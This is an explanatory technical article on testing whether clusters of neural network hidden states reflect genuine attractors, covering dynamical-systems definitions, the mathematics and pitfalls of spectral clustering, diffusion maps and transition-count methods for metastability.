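# Testing for low-dimensional attractors in neural networks with spectral clustering

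## What is an attractor, and how does it differ from a cluster?

An attractor is a set of states that a system moves towards from nearby starting points and then stays near. A marble in a bowl has one at the bottom. Neuroscientists use attractors to explain how a brain holds a memory for a few seconds or keeps track of which way an animal is facing, and Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, count this work among the biggest successes of their field. Researchers who study artificial neural networks also look for attractors among hidden states, the vectors of internal activations that a network holds at each point in its computation. One way is to record many hidden states and group them with spectral clustering, an algorithm that groups points through chains of close neighbours. Sometimes the points form a few tight groups or lie along a line or a ring,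 and it is then easy to call the result an attractor.

"Attractor" may be the wrong word for a cluster. A cluster is a group of sampled states that lie closer to each other than to the rest, so it depends on the sample and the chosen distance. An attractor depends on the rule that moves states from one step to the next, and calling something an attractor implies a prediction about unsampled states. Clusters and attractors often occur together, but either can occur alone.

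### A map with two wells

An update rule is a function that takes the present state and returns the next one. For a recurrent network, the kind that feeds its hidden state back into itself, Kim, Larsen and Parkes (2023), in *Shaping dynamical neural computations using spatiotemporal constraints*, write the rule as r(t+1) = f(r(t), u(t)), where r is the hidden state and u is the input at that step. Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but a single number x is enough to show most of what matters here. Take the rule

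x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1 (x(t) − x(t)³)

This is gradient descent with step size 0.1 on the curve (x² − 1)²/4, which has valleys, or wells, at −1 and 1. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) uses the same curve to illustrate how training can become unstable.

A fixed point is a state that the rule returns unchanged. Here that requires x = x³, so the fixed points are −1, 0 and 1. The derivative of the rule is 1.1 − 0.3x². It equals 0.8 at −1 and 1, so a small displacement from either point shrinks by a fifth at every step. At 0 it equals 1.1, so a small displacement grows by a tenth at every step. For example, a state that starts at 0.1 reaches 0.25 after ten steps, 0.57 after twenty and 0.89 after thirty. A fixed point is stable if small displacements stay small, and at −1 and 1 they also die out. With many coordinates, the Jacobian, the matrix of all the derivatives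 of the rule, replaces the single derivative. In *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025) call a fixed point an attractor when every eigenvalue of the Jacobian there is below one in absolute value.

Stability is a property of the update rule and can't be determined from the valley's shape alone. If the step size rises from 0.1 to anything above 1, the rule's derivative at the bottom of each valley falls below −1, and nearby states overshoot the bottom by more each time. The valleys then no longer attract states, even though the curve is unchanged.

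The basin of attraction of a state is the set of all starting points that lead to it. The basin of the fixed point at 1 includes everything between 0 and about 3.3, and the basin of the fixed point at −1 includes everything between about −3.3 and 0. The point 0 is on the boundary between them.

Attractors need not be single points. *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), which studies networks that reapply one rule, describes a limit cycle as states that repeat after a fixed number of steps. The two-well map has a limit cycle if the sign of its output is reversed, because states near the wells then switch sides at every step and approach the sequence −1, 1, −1, 1. On a chaotic attractor, states never repeat and small differences grow. A continuous attractor is a line, ring or surface of resting states. For example, the rule that sends (x, y) to (x, 0.8y)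 has the line y = 0 as a continuous attractor, because it shrinks any displacement off the line and preserves any displacement along it. *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation* (Chen, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes the brain's compass as a ring of activity patterns, with one position for each heading. No single point on such a ring is an attractor, because a neighbour on the ring does not move towards it.

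A metastable set holds states for a long time, but not permanently. If we add a small random kick to the two-well map at every step, each well becomes a metastable set. A state may stay near 1 for thousands of steps before crossing to −1. Farid gives the classical formula for the continuous-time version, in which the average wait before crossing grows exponentially with the height of the barrier (here 1/4) divided by the intensity of the noise. Halving the noise intensity can therefore turn a short stay into one too long to observe ending in an experiment.

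Mathematicians have proposed several general definitions of an attractor, and they are not equivalent. The lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion* define an attracting set by three conditions: the rule maps the set onto itself, states that start close enough to the set stay close, and all states in some neighbourhood converge to it. None of these conditions follows from the other two. For example, a rule on a circle can bring every point round to 0 eventually, but send points just past 0 nearly the whole way round first. The point 0 then meets the convergence condition but fails the requirement that nearby states stay close. In 1985 Milnor proposed a looser definition, which requires a positive probability that a randomly chosen starting state ends up at the set. The point 0 would qualify under that definition.

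Khona and Fiete also require the set to be minimal, and the two-well map shows why. The rule maps the whole interval from −1 to 1 onto itself and draws in states from outside, so the interval meets all three conditions in the lecture notes. Someone who found hidden states spread along that interval might report a line attractor, although every state between the ends except 0 moves toward one of them.

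The word "attractor" only describes where states go, and doesn't imply a purpose or a hidden force. According to the lecture notes, a group of evolutionary biologists objected to the word because it seemed to imply one or the other.

### The same picture with nothing attracting

When the two-well map runs for 40 steps from a thousand random starting points between −2 and 2, about 95% of the points end up within 0.015 of −1 or 1. Any reasonable clustering algorithm will divide the points into two groups.

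The same thousand positions could instead follow the rule x(t+1) = x(t), under which every point stays where it is. The histogram and the distances between points are the same, so the algorithm must return the same two groups. But this rule has no attractors. Its derivative is 1 everywhere, so a disturbance neither shrinks nor grows. After a push from 1 to 0.7, a point returns to 0.94 in ten steps under the two-well map but stays at 0.7 under this rule.

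Recording the points over time does little to distinguish the two rules once the points have settled, because a point at 1 stays at 1 under both. The rules differ in what they do to states outside the clusters, and a sample of settled states contains hardly any of these.

The twin, in which nothing moves, is an old problem case for definitions of an attractor. Ruelle (1981), in *Small Random Perturbations of Dynamical Systems and the Definition of Attractors*, noted that in such a system one can call every point an attractor or call the whole space one, and chose the whole space. Under either convention, the two clusters are no more attractors than any other part of the space. Khona and Fiete consider a brain circuit of this kind, tuned so that every state is neutrally stable. It could still add up its inputs, but it could not correct errors or complete a partial memory.

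### What counts as time in a network

The textbook definition of an attractor assumes that the same rule applies at every step. Whether this holds in a neural network depends on what counts as a step, which is commonly a recurrence, a layer, a generated token, or a pass of a text loop.

The definition of an attractor fits recurrent computation best. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a short code and then rebuilds the input from the code, can run in a closed loop by repeatedly decoding the code and encoding the result. Fumero and colleagues use this loop, and the definition applies to it unchanged because it repeats one fixed map and takes no outside input. Ordinary recurrent networks also reuse their weights, but their input keeps changing. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* therefore states that the strict definition does not apply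 to its network and adopts the term "input-induced attractors" instead. The simplest remedy is to hold the input constant, which fixes the update rule, and look for attractors of that rule.

Attractors are harder to define across a network's layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each layer reads a running vector for every token, called the residual stream, and adds something to it. One can treat depth as time and follow that vector from layer to layer, but each layer has its own weights, so layer 11 may move a state that layer 10 would leave unchanged. Suppose every layer applied the two-well map with both wells shifted 0.01 to the right of their positions in the previous layer. The states would still gather into two tight groups that followed the wells, but no state would ever be fixed. So states can still converge when the weights change between layers,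 but the set they converge to generally doesn't map onto itself, as an attractor must. *Analogies between Transformer Layers and Power Method* (2026) points out that this problem would go away if all layers shared their weights. Language models that loop one block of layers are built in much this way.

Networks also have few layers. Farid puts the range at 6 to about 100 and concludes that ideas about long-run behaviour need finite-time replacements. In the two-well map, a state that starts at 0.001 has only reached 0.02 after 32 steps, so an observer who sees only 32 layers could easily mistake the unstable point 0 for a stable one. Attractors can be defined for rules that change over time, but the usual definitions move the starting time back towards minus infinity, which is impossible in a stack of 32 layers. In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa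 (2026) use "basin" for a set of states that lead to the same output through the remaining layers, and they state that this is not an attractor basin in the strict sense.

A language model writes by choosing a token (a word or a piece of one), appending it to the text and running again, so each generated token can also count as a step. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, call a path across tokens horizontal and a path across layers vertical. The weights stay the same along a horizontal path, but two other problems arise.

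Random sampling makes attractors harder to define for language models. When the model samples its next token, the same state can lead to different successors, and if every token has some probability, there is no proper subset of texts that the process is certain to stay in forever. An attractor is therefore better defined by how likely the text is to enter a region and how likely it is to stay there. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses these two probabilities to define attractors in reasoning text. It also has to exclude any candidate that covers 60% or more of the clusters, because a set that large meets the definition almost automatically, as the whole space does under Ruelle's definition.

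The other problem is that the context grows at each step, so, strictly speaking, even a model stuck repeating one phrase never returns to an earlier state. Farid notes that descriptions of loops and attractors in generated text refer to a projection of the state, such as the last few tokens. Jaca and colleagues avoid the growth by using a fixed-length window that drops its oldest entry at each step. This gives a map from a space to itself, but the map ignores whatever has left the window.

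In a text loop, the model's whole output becomes its next input, as when it repeatedly paraphrases its own paraphrase. The model and instruction stay the same on every pass, and the text need not get longer. If the model always picks the most likely token, the loop is a deterministic map on texts, though one still has to define which texts are near each other. If it samples tokens instead, attractors have to be described in terms of probabilities.

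### Low-dimensional, clustered, attracting

Hidden states are low-dimensional if a few numbers are enough to describe them. In *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) distinguish two kinds of dimension. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a state within the set of states, and embedding dimension is the number of independent directions in activation space that the set spans. A ring has intrinsic dimension one, but its embedding dimension is two if it lies flat and can be much larger if it twists through the space.

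Low dimensionality, clustering and attraction are separate properties, so evidence for one can at most make another more plausible. Points spread evenly around a ring are low-dimensional but form no clusters. Two round clouds with noise in all 4,096 directions are clustered, yet the data is high-dimensional. The non-attracting twin has clusters without attraction, and a ring attractor has no clusters if its states cover the ring evenly.

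Khona and Fiete point out that a circuit's states can be low-dimensional and recover from a disturbance even if the circuit has no attractors of its own. If the inputs vary in only a few ways, the states will too. A one-way projection into the circuit can also erase a disturbance, because the next input overwrites it. They regard it as decisive evidence of an attractor when the same set of states persists across very different conditions, including after the input that selects among them has gone.

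*Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (Chytas and Singh, 2026) merges the claim that hidden states form clusters with the claim that they move towards attractors. Chytas and Singh plot hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B for 28 prompts about four fictional worlds and find four clear groups at layer 24. They propose that the layers act as contractions towards an attractor for each concept. By default, they compute the attractor as the average of the hidden states at one layer, which is a cluster centre. They also fit a repeated map from the first layer to the later one, but they require the map to be contractive before fitting it, so it would have an attracting fixed point whatever the data looked like. Their finding that prompts on one topic end up closer together than they began is evidence of convergence, but it does not show that a state placed between two groups would move to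 either.

The difference between an attractor and a cluster doesn't matter for some purposes. Chytas and Singh block answers about a given author by checking how close the hidden state is to the stored average, which requires only a cluster. The difference matters a lot to interpretability researchers, who often edit a hidden state and watch the output to learn how the network computes its answer. Inside a basin, a small edit fades, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the edited direction has no function. A larger edit that crosses the boundary flips the outcome. Khona and Fiete describe this pattern in a premotor area of the mouse brain, where the circuit either erased a disturbance or jumped to the opposite state, after which the animal made the wrong move. In the non-attracting twin, an edit of any size would stay. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) reports self-correction after perturbation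 in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, so language models may partly undo such edits.

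## How does spectral clustering find groups among hidden states?

Spectral clustering turns recorded states into a graph, in which weighted edges join similar states, and cuts the graph where its connections are weakest. A group can therefore be long, curved or wrapped around another group, provided a chain of near neighbours connects it. The result can depend heavily on how the graph is built. In *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, von Luxburg (2007) gives rules of thumb for building the graph but warns that none of them has a firm theoretical basis.

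### The procedure

The first step is to collect hidden states. In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated why a language model's answer can change when someone reorders the documents in its prompt. For each question, they ran the model on five documents in all 120 possible orders. From each run they kept the final layer's hidden state at the last token before the answer, which gave them 120 points to cluster.

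The next step is to measure how similar the hidden states are to each other. Zhang and colleagues start from cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. They convert it into a weight, exp(−(1 − cosine)/σ). The Gaussian kernel, exp(−distance²/(2σ²)), is a more common choice and uses Euclidean distance. In both formulas, the kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls as points get further apart.

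The weights define the similarity graph. One can keep an edge between every pair of points, as Zhang and colleagues do, or only the edges from each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours. Either way the result is a matrix W, whose entry w_ij is the weight of the edge between points i and j. The degree of a point is the sum of its edge weights. With the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D, the graph Laplacian is

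L = D − W

Two normalised versions of the graph Laplacian correct for differences in degree. They are L_rw = I − D⁻¹W and L_sym = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2), where I is the identity matrix. Both have the same eigenvalues.

To find k clusters, spectral clustering computes the k eigenvectors of the Laplacian with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector has one entry per point, so together they give every point k new coordinates. Spectral clustering then runs k-means on these coordinates. K-means starts with k centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

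### Why the lowest eigenvectors mark out groups

Suppose every point i has a number f_i. Then

fᵀLf = Σ w_ij (f_i − f_j)²

where the sum runs over the edges. The total is small when points with a heavy edge between them have similar numbers. For an eigenvector of length 1, the total equals the eigenvalue, so the lowest eigenvectors are the ones that change least across heavy edges.

The total is zero only if f has the same value at both ends of every edge. This means f is constant on each connected piece of the graph but can differ between pieces. If the graph has k pieces, k values can be chosen independently, so L has exactly k zero eigenvalues. All the points in a piece then get the same new coordinates, and k-means only has to separate k distinct locations.

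In real data, a few weak edges usually connect the groups, which makes a small change to L. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far this change can rotate the space spanned by the lowest k eigenvectors. The limit is the size of the change divided by the eigengap, the distance from the kth eigenvalue to the next one. If the eigengap is large, the new coordinates stay close to the ideal ones.

### Two triangles

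Take six points that form two triangles. Edges inside the triangles have weight 1, and a single edge of weight 0.1 runs between points 3 and 4. The Laplacian is

```
  2    -1    -1     0     0     0
 -1     2    -1     0     0     0
 -1    -1    2.1  -0.1    0     0
  0     0   -0.1   2.1   -1    -1
  0     0     0    -1     2    -1
  0     0     0    -1    -1     2
```

Since the graph is symmetric, it makes sense to try an eigenvector of the form (a, a, b, −b, −a, −a). The rows for points 1 and 3 then require

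a − b = λa

2.2b − 2a = λb

Eliminating a and b leaves λ² − 3.2λ + 0.2 = 0, with solutions of about 0.064 and 3.136. The constant vector has eigenvalue 0. The other three eigenvectors, such as (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0), vary within the triangles and have eigenvalue 3.

The eigenvalues are 0, 0.064, 3, 3, 3 and 3.136. The large gap after the second one indicates two clusters. Without the weak edge, the first two would both be 0. The second eigenvector is about (0.42, 0.42, 0.39, −0.39, −0.42, −0.42). Its positive entries correspond to points 1 to 3, which form one cluster, and its negative entries to points 4 to 6, which form the other.

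### Cutting a graph into balanced parts

The same eigenvectors also arise from the problem of dividing the graph so that the edges between groups have as little total weight as possible. Minimising that weight alone often cuts off a single poorly connected point. RatioCut avoids this by dividing the weight of the cut by the number of points in each group and adding the results. Separating the two triangles gives 0.1/3 + 0.1/3, or about 0.067, while cutting off point 1 alone gives 2/1 + 2/5 = 2.4. The normalised cut divides by the total degree of each group instead.

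Finding the best balanced cut is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for all large graphs. Spectral clustering solves an easier problem. An exact solution for two groups would allow f only two values, one per group. If f may take any values, the solution is the second eigenvector of L for RatioCut, or of L_rw for the normalised cut. Klus and Trower (2023), in *Transfer operators on graphs*, also interpret the method using random walks, in which a walker moving along the edges rarely leaves a good cluster.

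Allowing more values can only lower the minimum, which is why the eigenvalue 0.064 is slightly below the true RatioCut of 0.067. The two nearly agree here, but spectral clustering is not guaranteed to find a cut close to the best one. Von Luxburg cites a graph shaped like a ladder with some rungs missing. With 200 points, the best cut crosses 2 edges, but the spectral method's cut crosses 50.

### How many clusters?

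The usual rule is to choose k so that the first k eigenvalues are small and the next is much larger. This works well when clusters are distinct, but badly when they overlap. In von Luxburg's example of four Gaussian clusters, the gap after the fourth eigenvalue shrinks and then disappears as the clusters spread into each other. The rule can also fail on clusters that are easy to see. Maggioni and Murphy (2018), in *Learning by Unsupervised Nonlinear Diffusion*, tried it on three elongated clusters, and it indicated one cluster at every kernel width.

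If there is no gap at all, the answer is arbitrary. Splitting the two-triangle graph into three clusters requires a third eigenvector, but the third, fourth and fifth eigenvalues are all 3, so any mixture of their eigenvectors could serve as the third. *Exact Selective Inference for Spectral Clustering via Piecewise-Constant Graph Perturbation* (2026), which develops a statistical test for spectral clusters, treats such cases as invalid.

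The algorithm returns k groups whether or not the data contains any. Zhang and colleagues choose k from the largest gap but set a minimum of two, so their method cannot put all 120 states in a single group. They check the clusters against the model's answers by decoding the state nearest each cluster's centre and comparing its answer with those of the other members. On Llama 3 8B, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rises from 69.3 at layer 8 to 83.9 at the final layer. On Qwen3 8B it rises from 77.9 to 87.6. The clusters clearly carry information about the answer, which is least surprising in the final layer, where this state determines the answer's first token.

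### Choices that change the answer

*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that between one and five of 768 coordinates dominated the cosine similarity between hidden states in the later layers of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Two states with the same value in that coordinate and nothing else in common would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

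Switching to Euclidean distance helps if the large coordinate is constant, because it then cancels out. If the coordinate varies a lot between states, it dominates Euclidean distance too. In layer 11 of BERT, removing a single coordinate left cosine similarities that explained less than 5% of the variance in the original ones. Clustering those states would mostly group them by the value of that one coordinate. The coordinates that dominated similarity were not the ones that mattered most to the models' predictions.

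Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), which clusters token sequences by a set of measurements on a language model, does this and then subtracts each sequence's own mean. Otherwise, variation common to all the sequences would outweigh the differences between them.

In newer models, particular tokens cause a related problem. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) studies "massive activations" in Llama and Qwen models. These are values in a few coordinates of a few tokens that are often several orders of magnitude larger than usual. They appear in an early layer and last until near the end of the network. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B the state of such a token hardly changes with the input or from one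 middle layer to the next. In a sample that mixes all token positions, these tokens would form a tight cluster, far from the other states and unrelated to what the text is about, so it helps to check which tokens a cluster contains before interpreting it.

**Layer normalisation.** In these models, each block receives a copy of the residual stream rescaled by RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its length and multiplies it by the square root of its dimension d. Clustering the raw stream by Euclidean distance therefore uses differences in length that the next block never receives. After rescaling, all vectors have the same length and squared Euclidean distance equals 2d(1 − cosine), so Euclidean distance and cosine distance rank all pairs identically. (Real models also multiply each coordinate by a learned scale, which can change the ranking if included.) Normalisation doesn't remove the massive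 activations, though. Sun and colleagues show that it turns the tokens with these activations into nearly constant vectors with only a few sizeable coordinates.

The settled states of the two-well map, which lie very close to −1 or 1, show how the kernel width σ affects clustering. With a Gaussian kernel and σ = 0.1, points 0.01 apart have a weight of 0.995 and points in opposite wells have a weight of e⁻²⁰⁰, so the two groups are obvious. With σ = 2, the weight between the wells rises to 0.61 and the contrast mostly disappears. With σ = 0.001, even points 0.01 apart have a weight of only e⁻⁵⁰, and each group breaks into fragments. *Improving Spectral Clustering using the Asymptotic Value of the Normalised Cut* (2017) describes the same trade-off, in which a wide kernel makes curved clusters hard to separate and a narrow one tends to split off outliers.

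**Number of neighbours.** Von Luxburg recommends trying the nearest-neighbour graph first because it is less sensitive to poor parameter choices. The number of neighbours should be roughly the logarithm of the number of points (about 7 for a thousand states), and large enough to keep the graph connected. If the graph has more disconnected pieces than the number of clusters requested, the algorithm returns pieces as clusters. Using more neighbours adds edges between groups and can hide a real division.

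With the unnormalised Laplacian L, some of the lowest eigenvectors can be close to zero everywhere except at one point, so that point alone forms a "cluster". Von Luxburg shows this on 200 points from four Gaussians as the kernel gets wider. On similar data, *Consistency of spectral clustering* (2008) finds that the normalised eigenvectors remain informative even at σ = 50, and it proves that they converge as the sample grows, under standard assumptions. Both works recommend normalising. Von Luxburg prefers L_rw to L_sym because the eigenvectors of L_sym can be misleading when some points have very low degree.

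Reducing the number of dimensions before clustering can make it easier to find the groups. *Path-Based Spectral Clustering* (2017) notes that points in high-dimensional data tend to lie far even from their nearest neighbours. For example, two round Gaussian clusters in 4,096 dimensions might have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and centres 6 apart. They hardly overlap along the line between the centres. But two points from the same cluster are typically 90.5 apart and two from different clusters 90.7, with a spread of about 1 in both cases, so many of a point's nearest neighbours belong to the other cluster. Principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance, would recover the division from a thousand such points.

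PCA can also discard the direction that separates the groups. This can happen when a few huge coordinates account for most of the variance, because the first components will then describe those coordinates. Standardising before PCA reduces this risk.

### Other clustering methods

K-means applied directly to hidden states is fast and easy to interpret, since each cluster has a centre that one can decode or compare with new states. But it works poorly unless the clusters are roughly round and well separated. For example, if the states formed a ring around a central blob, k-means would cut the ring into slices. Outliers can also pull the centres away from the rest of their clusters.

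A Gaussian mixture model fits a bell-shaped distribution to each cluster. It allows stretched clusters and gives each point a probability of belonging to each one. But in 4,096 dimensions, one unrestricted Gaussian has about 8.4 million variances and covariances to estimate, so in practice one has to restrict its shape or reduce the dimension first. Maggioni and Murphy suggest replacing k-means with a Gaussian mixture in the last step of spectral clustering, where each point has only a few coordinates.

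Density-based methods treat clusters as crowded regions separated by emptier space. DBSCAN links points that are close together and have many neighbours, and labels isolated points as noise. It doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, but the result depends heavily on the distance threshold and the minimum number of neighbours. Mean-shift repeatedly moves each point towards the densest area nearby and groups the points that end up together. This could easily confuse someone looking for attractors, because the points converge under the clustering algorithm's update rule, whatever the network does.

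Density peaks clustering, a more recent method, uses dense points that are far from any denser point as cluster centres. Maggioni and Murphy found that it worked on round clusters of very different sizes, where spectral clustering fails, but that it failed on long or curved clusters with more than one dense region.

### When a large cluster hides small ones

Spectral clustering can split one big group and merge two small ones. For example, if we add a separate chain of 20 points to the two triangles, with edges of weight 1 between neighbours, most people would count three groups. The second eigenvalue of the chain on its own is 2 − 2cos(π/20), or about 0.025, so the lowest eigenvalues of the whole graph are 0, 0, 0.025 and 0.064. The third eigenvector changes sign halfway along the chain and is zero on both triangles. When set to find three clusters, the algorithm therefore splits the chain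 in half and puts the triangles together.

This happens because the sum in fᵀLf squares each difference. An eigenvector can change gradually along the chain in many small steps, which adds little to the total, but separating the triangles takes one big jump. Normalising doesn't help here, since L_rw puts the eigenvalues in the same order. Spectral clustering divides a line or ring of states in the same way, even when it contains no groups.

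Nadler and Galun (2007), in *Fundamental Limitations of Spectral Clustering*, demonstrated the problem on three round Gaussian clusters in the plane. The large cluster had a standard deviation of 2, and the two small ones, with centres 2 apart, had a standard deviation of 0.5. In a sample of 1,000 points, the second eigenvector separated the large cluster from the small ones. The third and fourth described only variation inside the large cluster, and the fifth separated the small ones from each other. Standard spectral clustering with three clusters therefore failed at every kernel width. Running k-means on five eigenvectors didn't give satisfactory results either.

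Adapting the kernel width to the local density fixed this example, in which the large cluster was sparse. The adaptation failed when Nadler and Galun put 80% of the points in the large cluster, making it about as dense as the small ones.

They also found a case in which minimising the normalised cut is the wrong goal. A small round cluster slightly overlaps a long strip that is thinner than the overlap. Cutting across the strip gives a lower normalised cut than separating it from the round cluster, so even an exact solution to the NP-hard problem would divide the strip.

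Maggioni and Murphy propose a method that combines density with distances based on a random walk of adjustable length, and it performs well on the three Gaussians. *Towards Spectroscopy* deals with a similar imbalance in language model data, where a local search for a well-separated group tends to return the dense main body of the data when it starts from a random point. The paper therefore repeats the search, each time removing the points already grouped, so that smaller clusters can emerge.

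## When do the groups correspond to stable states of the dynamics?

A random walker on the similarity graph rarely leaves a good cluster, just as a system rarely leaves a metastable set. Clusters therefore correspond to metastable sets if the walker moves in much the same way as the network's hidden state. But the walker's steps depend only on distances between points, while the hidden state changes according to the network's update rule. The two kinds of motion agree for one class of systems, and for all others the analysis has to use the order in which the states occurred.

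### What the density of points reveals

Nadler, Lafon and colleagues (2008), in *Diffusion Maps, Spectral Clustering and Reaction Coordinates of Dynamical Systems*, worked out what happens to the random walk as the sample grows. They write the density of the points as p(x) = e^(−U(x)), so U is low where points are crowded, and a cluster is a well in U. As the number of points goes to infinity and the kernel width then shrinks to zero, the walk turns into a diffusion, which combines random jiggling with a downhill drift. Its eigenvectors converge to the eigenfunctions of a Fokker–Planck operator,

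Δψ − 2∇U·∇ψ

where the first term describes the jiggling and the second describes the drift.

Now take a physical system that drifts downhill on U and receives random kicks:

dx/dt = −∇U(x) + √2 × noise

If the system runs for long enough, its states reach an equilibrium density of e^(−U). The system's operator is Δψ − ∇U·∇ψ, without the factor of 2 that appears in the graph's operator. A graph built from a sample of these states therefore gives a landscape with wells in the right places, but twice as deep as the system's.

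The extra depth distorts the timing because waits grow exponentially with the height of the barrier. A barrier of 5 contributes a factor of e⁵, or about 150, while a barrier of 10 contributes about 22,000. Nadler and colleagues therefore warn that the graph's eigenvalues don't generally match the system's. The wells are still preserved, and when there are two deep ones, the second eigenvector is roughly 1 in one well and −1 in the other, switching sharply near the barrier.

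Correcting for density before normalising removes the distortion. The correction divides each weight by the estimated densities at its two points, each raised to a power α, which changes the 2 in the operator to 2(1 − α). Ordinary spectral clustering has α = 0. Setting α = 1/2 gives the operator of the physical system, so the time scales are also correct. Setting α = 1 removes the drift, so the operator depends only on the shape of the region the points occupy. The leading eigenvectors, used as coordinates, form a diffusion map. For a landscape with two deep wells and a shallow one, Nadler and colleagues found that the map was a triangle with a well at each corner, which showed both the direct route between the deep wells and the detour through the shallow one.

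A landscape with k deep wells produces k eigenvalues of the walk close to 1, followed by a gap, but a gap can also appear without wells. In *Diffusion Maps, Spectral Clustering and Eigenfunctions of Fokker-Planck Operators*, Nadler, Lafon and colleagues consider points spread evenly through two large containers joined by a narrow tube. U is constant, so there are no wells, but the walker takes a very long time to find the tube. The second eigenvector is nearly constant in each container, just as it would be for two wells. So even under ideal conditions, a gap may only mean that the region has a bottleneck. Repeating the analysis with α = 1 can help, because a division that comes from shape alone will remain.

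### Assumptions that hidden states usually break

Any sample has a density, so we can always define U and find its wells. But we can treat those wells as features of the dynamics only if the sample comes from a system at equilibrium that drifts straight downhill on U, with noise that is equally strong in every direction and a rule that stays the same over time. The non-attracting twin of the two-well map breaks these assumptions completely, yet its graph gives the same eigenvalues and crossing time as the original's.

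Hidden states rarely come from an equilibrium distribution. Researchers usually run a network on inputs they choose, and their choice affects the density of the states. For example, if 90% of the starting points of the two-well map lie to the right of 0, the right-hand cluster will contain nine times as many points as the left. The right well of U will then be deeper by ln 9, or about 2.2, although the map's two wells are identical. Similarly, Chytas and Singh's prompts about four fictional worlds would produce four dense regions in any layer that represents the topic, regardless of what the layers do to states between those regions.

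Most trained networks also add no noise when they run. Without noise, states in the two-well map never cross the barrier, and the clusters keep narrowing instead of settling at a fixed width. If a cluster of hidden states in a trained network has a stable width, the spread probably comes from differences between inputs, so it is weak evidence of how strongly, if at all, the dynamics pull the states together.

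The assumption of downhill drift fails for most recurrent networks. If a system moves downhill on some landscape, its Jacobian consists of the landscape's second derivatives, up to sign, and must be symmetric because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. The Jacobian of a recurrent network depends on its recurrent weights, and nothing in ordinary training makes those weights symmetric.

An asymmetric system can have the same density as a symmetric one. For example, states that drift towards a centre while noise pushes them about can form a round Gaussian cloud. Adding a rotation around the centre carries states along circles of equal density, so the density doesn't change however fast they turn, and the rotation can't be detected from any graph built from distances. A downhill system at equilibrium is reversible, meaning that a recording played backwards looks statistically the same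 as one played forwards, but the rotation destroys this property.

### Counting transitions

If we record the order of the states, we can drop several of these assumptions. The transfer operator is the rule that moves a distribution over states one step forward in time. It is linear even if the update rule isn't, so it has eigenvalues that describe the system as a whole. *Entropic Transfer Operators* (Junge, Matthes and Schmitzer, 2022) describes Ulam's method, the standard way to estimate the operator. The method splits the state space into small regions, counts how often a state in region i is in region j one lag later, and divides each row of counts by its total to get a matrix of transition probabilities.

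One eigenvalue of this matrix is always 1, and it corresponds to a distribution that the dynamics leave unchanged. A real eigenvalue just below 1 corresponds to a pattern that fades slowly, and the signs of its eigenvector divide the regions into two metastable sets. Other eigenvalues with absolute value 1 indicate cycles. For example, the two-well map with its sign reversed has an eigenvalue of −1 because its states swap wells at every step.

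After n lags, a pattern with eigenvalue λ has shrunk by a factor of λⁿ. If the lag is τ steps, it falls to 1/e of its original size, or about 37%, after

t = −τ / ln λ

steps, which is the implied time scale.

Suppose a long recording visits two regions, A and B, with these transition probabilities at a lag of one step:

| | to A | to B |
|---|---|---|
| from A | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| from B | 0.01 | 0.99 |

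The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, 1.97, and the first is 1, so the second is 0.97. The implied time scale is −1/ln 0.97, or about 33 steps. This is shorter than the average stay, 50 steps in A and 100 in B, because it measures how fast the influence of the starting region fades, and exits from both regions contribute to that. A system that starts in A has a 58% chance of being there 33 steps later and a 37% chance after 100 steps. In the long run, the system spends a third of its time in A.

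Now shuffle the recording into a random order. The next state no longer depends on the present one, so both rows become (1/3, 2/3). The second eigenvalue drops to 0, and so does the time scale. But the points are exactly where they were, so the similarity graph and its clusters haven't changed at all. Any argument that infers metastability from the clusters alone would apply equally to the shuffled recording. In practice the shuffled eigenvalue won't be exactly 0, but with 1,000 transitions it will typically be within a few hundredths of it. (Shuffling is one of several null models, and others test for different things.)

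An eigenvalue that exceeds those from shuffled data shows that states persist, which is a weaker property than attraction. In the two-well map, states between the wells move into one well or the other. In the non-attracting twin, every state stays in its region forever, so every eigenvalue is 1 and there is no gap. The missing gap distinguishes the twin from the two-well map only if the recording includes states outside the clusters. Persistence can also come from the input. If a text stays on one topic for 50 tokens, hidden states that simply encode the topic will stay in one region for 50 tokens.

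### Spectral clustering as a search for metastable sets

Klus and Trower show that spectral clustering of an undirected graph is equivalent to finding the metastable sets of a reversible process. The argument is short. The walker's transition matrix is S = D⁻¹W, and the normalised Laplacian is L_rw = I − S. The two matrices have the same eigenvectors, and the smallest eigenvalues of L_rw correspond to the largest eigenvalues of S. Moreover, a walk on an undirected graph satisfies

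π_i s_ij = π_j s_ji

where π_i is the share of time that the walker spends at point i in the long run. This means that it crosses from i to j as often as from j to i, so the walk is reversible.

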